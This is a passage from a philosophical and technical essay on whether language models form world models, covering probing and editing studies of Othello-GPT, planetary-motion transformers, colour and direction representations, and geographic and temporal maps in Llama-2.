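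This seems to conflict with the successful edits to Othello and chess models, but the methods differ. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the model has nearly chosen its move and may no longer use the board state. The Othello edits changed several layers, including earlier ones. The attack still shows that a model can represent the board accurately without using that representation reliably.

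### From Kepler to Newton

A model's internal structure should also affect how it learns new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models further on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the underlying state, then examined how each model generalized to other inputs. A model that relies on the state should give the same answer to any two inputs that share it.

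Their main example is planetary motion. Kepler described the shapes of orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². A transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. Each of four other samples gave a different formula. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simpler method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

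In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to how positions entered the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these embeddings only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers as input and added noise during training. When their transformer had a context of 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and forces with an R² of about 0.9. Shortening the context to two positions raised the R² for forces to 0.999 and lowered it for the ellipse to about 0.9.

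The version with the longer context also predicted better. So a transformer can lack Newton's model because it has something more like Kepler's, which suits the task. Failing to find one world model does not show that there is none. But the result is not evidence that the original transformer had a coherent world model. Liu and colleagues also used only probes, so they did not show that their models use what the probes found.

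Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a model further to predict the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They suggest that models tend to group together different boards that allow the same next moves, because predicting moves doesn't require telling those boards apart.

### How Othello-GPT works out its board

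In 2024, researchers traced part of the computation that produces Othello-GPT's internal board. They found many narrow rules tied to particular squares rather than a single procedure. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This update is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal, and some respond mainly to how far the game has gone.

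The researchers' best guess was that the model is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a more compact procedure running alongside. Vafa and colleagues cite this work to support their view that such models rely on heuristics and lack a coherent world model. But relying on heuristics is compatible with having a coherent world model, because these heuristics work together to produce a representation of the board. How a model computes a representation is a separate question from whether the result represents anything.

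The design of a transformer also makes a patchwork likely. A person updates the board after each move, but a transformer has to work out much of it afresh from the moves, because the finished board appears only in later layers, which the early layers at the next move cannot read. However, networks do not always rely on simple rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela represents future best moves, and that its choice in some positions depends on them. But Leela is given the board directly and does not learn from transcripts alone.

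### What counts as a world model

Some of this disagreement comes from the term itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition based on probing. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the first part of the network, which turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

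g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In Othello, w is the game, α(w) is the transcript, g is the probe and φ(w) is the board. The equation means that the probe reads the correct board from the activations.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could extract it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does, which researchers can check by editing it. It is "local" if these conditions hold only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models.

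The forces in Liu and colleagues' two-position model may not meet the emergence condition. Over short time steps, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to r(t+1) − 2r(t) + r(t−1), where r is its position. A model that predicts the next position from the last two therefore has all three terms, and would almost inevitably encode something close to the force.

This definition concerns a network's internals, while the compression and distinction tests use only its predictions, so they can give different results. A lookup table for noughts and crosses that listed every legal history would pass both tests without containing a model of the game. Conversely, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow the equation to hold only approximately, so a network that meets their definition may combine a world model with heuristics, and would then fail some tests of coherence.

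In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reach a similar view by dividing understanding into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and "the Golden Gate Bridge". It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features into facts and tracks changes; their example of such tracking is Othello-GPT. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that captures the rule behind many facts. They think models run simple heuristics alongside these mechanisms and may switch to a heuristic when it predicts well enough. Under this division, the odd force laws count against a principled understanding of gravity, but a model without that understanding could still track a planet's position.

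### No map, or a faulty one

One response to the failures is that these models represent nothing. If a taxi model's predictions at an intersection depend on the route taken to it, perhaps nothing inside the model represents that intersection, and the probe detects only something correlated with it. Another response is that the model has a partial map with mistakes, as people do. A commuter who knows two routes to the station may not realise that they cross, and may get lost when one is closed, but still has beliefs about where the station is.

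The kind of error matters more here than the number. If a model has the wrong board and plays moves that would be legal on it, it is natural to say that the model has the position wrong. Edits to Othello-GPT produce this pattern artificially. If the decoded board is right but the model still plays an illegal move, as in most of the errors from Balogh and Jelasity's attack on the board, the model has failed to use the information. The two taxi models trained on shortest routes, with real or altered street lengths, are the best candidates for having no map at all, given their compression scores and their collapse under detours. Yet a probe usually finds the right intersection even in these models, and Vafa's team did not test whether editing the decoded intersection would change the turns. The synthetic Othello model is much better described as having a mostly accurate map with some shortcuts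 around it.

The third step of the reply to Bender and Koller goes from "researchers can decode this property and change it" to "the activation represents it". This step fails for a model that has no representation. If the model has a faulty map instead, the step still holds for particular squares or places, but two more ambitious claims are weaker. The first is that a model's states are about a domain because their overall structure matches it, but the streets implied by the taxi models do not match Manhattan's. The second is that the states are about the discs on the board. A state that groups boards by their legal next moves may be about those moves instead, which brings it closer to being about text.

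An incoherent internal street map is not enough to show that a model's use of "Manhattan" fails to refer to the place. People with badly mistaken ideas about Manhattan's streets still refer to Manhattan when they use its name.

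## Colour and direction in models trained on text

Philosophers have long used colour as the standard example of something that words cannot convey. John Locke described a blind man who, after much study, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room knows every physical fact about colour vision, yet seems to learn something when she first sees red. If descriptions cannot teach a person about colour, a model trained only on text should have nothing inside it that matches colour.

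Knowing what red looks like is different from knowing that red is closer to orange than to green. A model might well learn the second from text, since people write about reddish oranges and describe the same sunset as pink or purple. Two studies tested this, one by examining models' activations and the other their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein use both studies as evidence that models have internal states whose relations mirror relations in the world.

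### Comparing two tables of distances

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, started from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of 330 coloured chips. They kept the 18 most common names, including "red", "olive", "peach" and "turquoise". They placed each name in CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow, in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The position of "olive", for example, is the average position of the chips people called olive.

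The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three transformers trained only on text. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, and ELECTRA learned to spot words that another network had swapped in. Abdou and colleagues put each colour name into 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red" or "I have a red skirt" and averaged the name's activations. They also tried the name alone and in random sentences from the web.

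An activation in these models has about a thousand numbers, while a CIELAB position has three, so researchers cannot compare the two directly. Instead, they use similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the relations between colours. They make one table of how different each pair of colours looks and another of how far apart the model's activations are for the same pair, then calculate the correlation between the tables. Here is an example with four colours and invented distances.

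| Pair | Difference to the eye | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 40 | 0.2 |
| Green, blue | 45 | 0.1 |
| Orange, green | 70 | 0.4 |
| Red, green | 90 | 0.6 |
| Orange, blue | 95 | 0.5 |
| Red, blue | 110 | 0.8 |

Abdou and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on order. For any two rows of the table, the columns can put the two colour pairs in the same order of distance or in opposite orders. Six rows give 15 such comparisons. The columns give opposite orders for two of them, the first row against the second and red–green against orange–blue, and the same order for the other 13. So τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders would give about 0.

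### A real but loose match

Abdou and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the CIELAB positions of the chips. The table below shows the results that *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* reports for each model's best layer with the simple sentences. For selectivity, the probe's score is the share of variance it explains, and the control task shuffles the chips' positions. The last two rows show simpler methods. One is fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector, and the other uses word counts, which record only which words tend to occur within three words of each colour name.

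| Source of the vectors | Similarity analysis (τ) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Word counts | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means the two tables agree on about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Shuffling the colours' positions made the correlations statistically insignificant, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. But the match is loose and comes mainly from broad groups. For example, in both CIELAB and BERT, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. The models did not reliably get the order right within these groups. The highest score, 0.33, came from one layer of RoBERTa when the input was just the colour name, but the average across RoBERTa's layers in that condition was only 0.02.

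The probe results are probably weaker evidence about the models than the similarity results, although they look much stronger. To get a vector for each chip, Abdou and colleagues mixed the vectors of its names in proportion to how many people used each one. If 40 people called a chip green and 11 called it turquoise, its vector is 40 parts "green" to 11 parts "turquoise". Those proportions contain a lot of information about the chip's colour, and they come from people who were looking at it. With only 18 names and hundreds of numbers per vector, a linear probe can recover the proportions from almost any set of vectors, even random ones. Shuffling the chips' positions doesn't detect this problem, because it also breaks the link between the chips and the names people gave them. The probes had a penalty on large weights, which could favour better vectors, but the scores in the table barely differ.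 Similarity analysis avoids the problem because it compares names with names.

On similarity analysis, fastText did about as well as the transformers, and even word counts captured part of the structure. Text therefore contains information about how colours relate, and simple methods can recover much of it. Size helped somewhat among four smaller versions of BERT, with the best τ rising from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.16 for the largest.

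The probes did worst on chips that people usually call green or blue, and warm colours generally matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which people communicated warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool. They suggest that this bias carries over into text. Colour names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, while names that describe many different things matched better. Names that occur more often in sentences like "the banana is yellow" did not match better, although such sentences might seem the most informative.

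These findings fit the idea that the models learned about colour from the way people write about it. They do not show that the models use what they learned, because Abdou and colleagues did not edit any activations to see whether the output would change. For colour, then, the study supports only the first step of the reply to Bender and Koller.

### Stranger names and newer models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, repeated the comparison with almost a million colour names that people had invented on a website, from "red pine brown" to "mysterious skyscape". The match between the models and colour space was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. Yet, given a few examples, the same models did surprisingly well at choosing comparatives, such as whether "rotten meat red" is darker or lighter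 than "ripe red pepper". Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models keep some structure learned through language but cannot translate it into positions in colour space.

In October 2026, the same researchers tested newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026). They studied five text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and one model that also learned from images, using colour descriptions in up to ten languages. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' representations scored between 0.0 and 0.2 against CIELAB. The scores peaked in the early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. Representations of colour descriptions in different languages matched each other more closely, at 0.15 to 0.7, though this match also weakened in later layers.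 The researchers conclude that text-only models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, but not the geometry of colour perception.

This supports the sceptic's view that the structure belongs to text, but a low score can have another cause. The distance between two activations reflects everything the model encodes about the two descriptions, and "shark skin" has many associations besides grey, so colour could be clearly encoded and still have little effect on the total distance. Two of the 2026 results support this explanation. The match was higher and lasted longer for standard colour chips than for people's freer descriptions, and linear probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy in the layers where the match peaked. The models therefore probably contain more information about colour than their overall distances suggest, although high probe accuracy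 has its usual limits as evidence.

### Showing GPT-3 which way is north

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-trained model could link a whole set of words to something new after seeing the links for only some of them. They gave GPT-3 (2020) and four smaller GPT-2 models a prompt with labelled examples followed by an unlabelled case, and checked which word each model produced. They did not look inside the models.

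For directions, each case was a grid of zeros with a single 1. A 1 in the middle of the top row meant "north", and a 1 in the bottom right corner meant "southeast". In the main test, the prompt might include examples of north, east and northeast, and GPT-3 had to label grids for south, west and southwest. For colours, each case was an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, so (255, 0, 0) was "red". The prompt gave names for 60 to 70 codes, and GPT-3 had to name others.

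Web pages contain many lists of RGB codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated each set of cases. In one rotated version, a 1 at the right-hand edge meant "north" and a 1 at the bottom meant "east". Every relation between the directions stayed the same, but memorised answers would be wrong. They also made scrambled versions that assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations. A model that relies on relations should do equally well on the original and rotated versions and badly on the scrambled versions. GPT-3's results followed this pattern.

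| GPT-3's task | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in the prompt, new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Directions not in the prompt | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours from a region not in the prompt | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours left out at random | 42% | 41% | 14% |

The GPT-2 models scored about 13% on the eight direction words, no better than random guessing. GPT-3 named only 7.3% of colours correctly when given their RGB codes without examples, which is further evidence against memorisation.

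The scoring method weakens the colour results, though. It accepted part of a name, so "blue" was correct for "navy blue", and the prompt always included the primary and secondary colours, such as red and blue. GPT-3 could score points by copying a word from the example with the most similar code. Similar codes stay similar under rotation but not under scrambling, so copying would produce much the same pattern of results as knowledge of how colours relate. Patel and Pavlick also scored the answers by exact match, which rules out simple copying because the full name was never in the prompt. By that measure, GPT-3 got 19% right on the original version and 8% on the scrambled one. This difference still seems to reflect some knowledge of colour relations, but less than one would infer from the headline figures.

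The direction results are cleaner, since "south" and "west" did not appear among the examples, but they are still modest. GPT-3's 30% accuracy is only a little over twice what guessing would achieve, though Goldstein and Levinstein write that it could "smoothly generalize" to new directions. When the prompt included only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 got 12% of the diagonal directions right. Current models would very probably do much better, but many of them also learn from images, so their success would be weaker evidence about what text alone can teach.

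### Colour without sight

People blind from birth also learn about colour largely through language. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which such people showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects are. Blind and sighted adults also judge the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Blind people do not seem to treat such words as merely abstract. Their brains respond differently to "rainbow" and "freedom", and differently again to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

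*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* similarly concludes, from people's words and gestures, that blind people's knowledge is broadly like that of sighted people but differs in finer points. Abdou and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, which represented the broad groups of colours but not a reliable order within them.

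These studies undermine the claim that nobody can know how colours relate without seeing them. They also show that a speaker can refer to a colour without having seen it, since a blind person who asks for the red jumper is asking for the red one. It does not follow that language models can do the same. Blind people handle coloured objects and talk with sighted people who correct their mistakes, and these interactions may be part of what connects their words to colours.

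Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, went beyond colour and asked four models to rate 4,442 ordinary words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

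Xu and colleagues counted how often a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. Models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. GPT-4 produced all six successes on the sensory and action scales. It also improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%.

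Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helps, but they acknowledge that its effect is hard to isolate because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-4's advantage may have had little to do with images.

The study also differs from the colour experiments in using the models' answers rather than their activations. Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, but the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked about human beings instead. A low score shows that a model is poor at predicting how people rate words, but not that it lacks internal states about smell or movement. It is also consistent with the colour findings, since Xu and colleagues hold that people can learn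 sensory concepts such as colour through language. They suggest that actions are harder partly because people describe them less often.

### Which colour is which

The evidence indicates that models trained on text can learn something about the relations among colours and among directions. This refutes the claim that text conveys nothing about colour, but it doesn't establish which colour a model's "red" refers to.

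The invented table of four colours illustrates the gap. Suppose someone matches the model's vectors to the wrong colours, swapping red with blue and orange with green. The model's distance between "blue" and "green", 0.1, now goes with the difference between red and orange, and its distance between "red" and "green", 0.6, goes with the difference between orange and blue. The right-hand column then reads 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8. These distances are in the same order as the differences people see, so τ is 1 for the wrong match, compared with 0.73 for the right one.

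Real colours are less symmetrical than this. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that human colour categories differ in size. With 18 names, far fewer swaps would go unnoticed. But Abdou and colleagues used the shared word to pair the model's vector for "red" with the chips that people call red, so their result cannot show that the structure alone would pick out the right colours. With a loose match, the structure is less likely to do so, since many wrong pairings might fit about as well.

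Patel and Pavlick's results with rotated grids support the same point about directions. GPT-3 did equally well whether the examples put north at the top or on the right. What it had learned about the relations between directions was compatible with either arrangement, and the examples in the prompt determined which one applied. But those examples connected "north" only to a position in a grid of digits.

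Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to, because several sets of properties can share the same structure, and they look to other conditions to settle it. Some philosophers think that a rich enough structure could fix content by itself. Williams (2025) objects in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such correspondences are too easy to find. Bender and Koller can accept the colour results, since they had already allowed that a model's vectors can capture similarities between words.

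Text contains more than relations among colours. People write that blood is red and grass is green, and a model that has learned this could tell the two colours apart even if swapping them left the relations among colours unchanged. But this would connect "red" to the colour red only if the model's states for "blood" and "grass" were already about blood and grass. Otherwise the model would only be connecting words to other words, like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary.

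## Maps of places and dates

Places and dates are a stricter test than colours because a city has one location and a death has one date, and researchers can look both up. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They used the three base versions of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and six models from the Pythia family. The basic input was a name, such as "Canary Islands" or "Cleopatra". They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activation at the name's last token.

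The table shows the probes' R² on names left out of their training data, at a layer 60% of the way through the model. A probe that predicted the average value for every item would score about 0.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
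| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher for larger models, and much higher for Llama-2 than for Pythia, probably because Llama-2 was trained on about seven times as much text. Adding a hidden layer to the probes improved accuracy little. Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a name made almost no difference, so the models seem to compute the information the probe uses whenever the name appears. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

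Gurnee and Tegmark took models that other people had already trained on general text, and trained only the probes. Williams mistakenly writes that they trained the language models on a tailored dataset of dates and locations, after which the models could answer questions about them. The difference matters for the philosophical argument, because it would be no surprise to find coordinates in models that had been taught a list of them. Here, the map must come either from what the models learned from ordinary text or from the fitting of the probe.

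### How much of the map is in the fit

The probe learns from the true coordinates of thousands of places, so it could supply a good deal of geography itself. Suppose an activation contains nothing geographical except three numbers, each of which is 1 if the place is in a certain country and 0 otherwise. A probe could then learn

latitude = 47 × France + 36 × Japan − 10 × Peru

and would put every French town at 47° north, near the middle of France. The model would know only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the same worry about the probes on Othello-GPT.

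Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that giving every place the average coordinates of its country produces an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than every Llama-2 probe. For historical figures, knowing the right century is enough for an R² of 1.00. A model could therefore score highly on these datasets without having a map or timeline.

Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated this problem and trained further probes on data that left out a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year. A probe trained without any French places, for example, cannot have learned where to put France. They measured the results by proximity error, the share of predictions that fall closer to an item's true place or date than the prediction for that item does. Chance is 0.5. For the 70B model, the error on places worldwide rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when their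 country was left out. The error for historical figures barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119, but the error for New York reached 0.43, not far from chance.

The probes tended to place countries left out of their training data in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, which the probe converts into human coordinates. They acknowledge that it does not rule out a hierarchy of simpler features. For example, if the model encodes that a place is in western Europe, a probe trained on Belgium and Spain would put France in roughly the right area even if the model had no finer map.

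Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving whole continents out of the probes' training data. The probes on Llama-2 7B then did worse than if they had given every missing place the average position of all the missing places, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This seems to count against the map, but the failure could come from the linear probes, which had to extend a straight-line rule to a part of the globe they were not trained on.

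Another approach is to do much less fitting. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used vectors for whole texts from commercial models. They took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period, such as early and late State of the Union speeches, and added up the differences:

d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

They then ranked the other speeches by how closely their vectors pointed along d, and got a fairly accurate chronological order. Because so few dates were used, the order must come mostly from the vectors. But a speech from 1991 and one from 2015 discuss different events in different words, so the order may reflect vocabulary.

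### Neurons and edits

Finding locations and dates with probes doesn't show that a model uses them. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons track location or date fairly well by themselves, across several kinds of thing, such as cities and natural landmarks. Unlike the probes, the neurons were not fitted to coordinates, so they are better evidence that the structure is the model's own.

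In one experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark held a "time neuron" in the 7B model at different fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They also set neurons to zero to see which predictions got worse. Without one of the "space neurons", the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes. But removing the time neurons, including the one from the first experiment, worsened predictions most where the title of a song or album came next. Those neurons may respond to pop music as much as to time.

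In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-Neo's internal representation of where cities are. They gave the model, which has 1.3 billion weights, prompts that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". They then adjusted the activation at the city's name in small steps, using the probe's error as a guide. Moving it eighty steps towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving it eighty steps away cut accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero.

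Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses an internal model of space. They suggest that improving the coordinates helped so little because the model was already performing close to its best. The collapse is ambiguous, however, because eighty steps that each increase the probe's error can push an activation far outside its normal range, which might spoil any prediction. For this test, Chen and colleagues report no comparison with equally large edits in other directions.

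Their most informative edit gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. They tested it with a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as they should if the location had changed. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer. By comparison, edits to Othello-GPT made almost all of the model's top moves fit the edited board.

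Results for arrangements of objects are stronger. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that edits to a three-dimensional spatial subspace changed a model's answers as intended in 446 of 600 cases. The edits worked every time for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5 times in 100 for "behind". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that patching activations shifts answers to spatial problems, though it describes the representations as fragmented and specific to each kind of task. These studies concern spatial reasoning problems, whereas a model can place Tokyo only if it learned the city's location during training.

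The second step of the reply to Bender and Koller has only modest support in the case of geography. A convincing edit would move Tokyo to Argentina in the model's representation and change the model's answers about the city's neighbours, time zone and season in July, but not its name or population.

### A map from three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, drew a rough map of the United States from newspaper text long before these models existed. They took samples of three to five million words from each of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. A standard compression method reduced each word's counts to a vector of 300 numbers, so that words from similar contexts had similar vectors. They then compared the vectors of 50 large cities and used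 a program to place the cities on a plane, with those that had similar vectors close together.

The program never received a coordinate. Yet one axis of the resulting plane correlated with longitude and the other with latitude.

| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
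| Direct word counts from the web | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 28 students in Memphis | 0.81 | 0.83 |

News stories often begin with a city followed by its state, and this alone might have brought Memphis and Nashville closer together. To check this, the study used web counts from a collection of a trillion words, which recorded only which city names occurred within a few words of each other. The results were similar. The students, who marked the cities on a blank sheet, did much better than either method.

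Louwerse and Zwaan point out that their method finds dimensions but not directions. A map with north and south reversed would fit the similarities equally well, just as the wrong pairing of colours did in the invented table. A probe avoids this problem only because the labels used to train it specify which way is north.

### Word vectors against Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that such work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Early language models did not improve much on these results. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found only limited geographic information in the models of the time. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) reports average errors in locating cities of 2,612 km for Word2Vec's fixed word vectors, 3,077 km for BERT and 4,498 km for GPT-2.

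Barenholtz trained linear probes on static embeddings of the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. Static embeddings are fixed word vectors that reflect only which words tend to occur together. For names with several words, he averaged the vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, so simple word associations account for about half of the variation. His probes on Llama-2 7B reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

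London in England and London in Ontario have the same averaged word vector, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. A simple algorithm had learned these from the words around links to each article and from the links between articles. The next table covers only the places and people that have an article vector. GloVe is one of the sets of word vectors.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
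|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama-2's on dates, although no network has processed the names. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, though, and the article vectors compare less well by median error. For places, Pythia's median error is about half theirs. The article vectors also have an advantage because each is already matched to the right place or person, while a language model has to work out the match from the name.

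Barenholtz argues that most of what Llama-2 adds is better sorting into countries and centuries, which richer word associations should also improve. Within a country, the Llama-2 probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. Within a century, they were almost no help in determining who died first.

One of Barenholtz's own results complicates this. He removed from the Llama-2 activations everything a linear map could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had apparently missed local geography because nearly all the variation it had to explain lay between countries. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains local geography that these vectors do not account for.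 The probes on places in the United States also support this, since knowing the country does not help locate places within it, although knowing the state would.

People also sort places coarsely, so coarse sorting is not a sign that a system lacks beliefs about places. Louwerse and Zwaan cite research in which people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, California. Reno is further west, but people seem to reason from the positions of the states.

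The comparison shows that very simple methods can recover a great deal of geography from text. One would therefore expect researchers to be able to decode a map from a model whether it had learned about the world or only how words go together. Barenholtz draws only this conclusion. He does not claim that language models lack a model of the world, and he notes that models larger than Llama-2 7B may do more than coarse sorting.

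### Why the months form a circle

Researchers can also derive some of these shapes mathematically. When they plot a model's vectors for the twelve months, the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to a regularity in text. They measure how strongly words i and j go together by roughly

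M = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

which compares how often the two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. For months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Simple embedding methods build their vectors from the strongest patterns in the table of these scores.

A version with four seasons shows why a circle results. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.1 with the opposite one.

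| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The patterns are the table's eigenvectors, lists of numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. The strongest, (1, 1, 1, 1), treats all seasons alike. The table multiplies the next two, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), by 0.9, and the last, (1, −1, 1, −1), by 0.3. Using the two middle patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). This arranges the seasons in order around a circle, using only how often words occur together.

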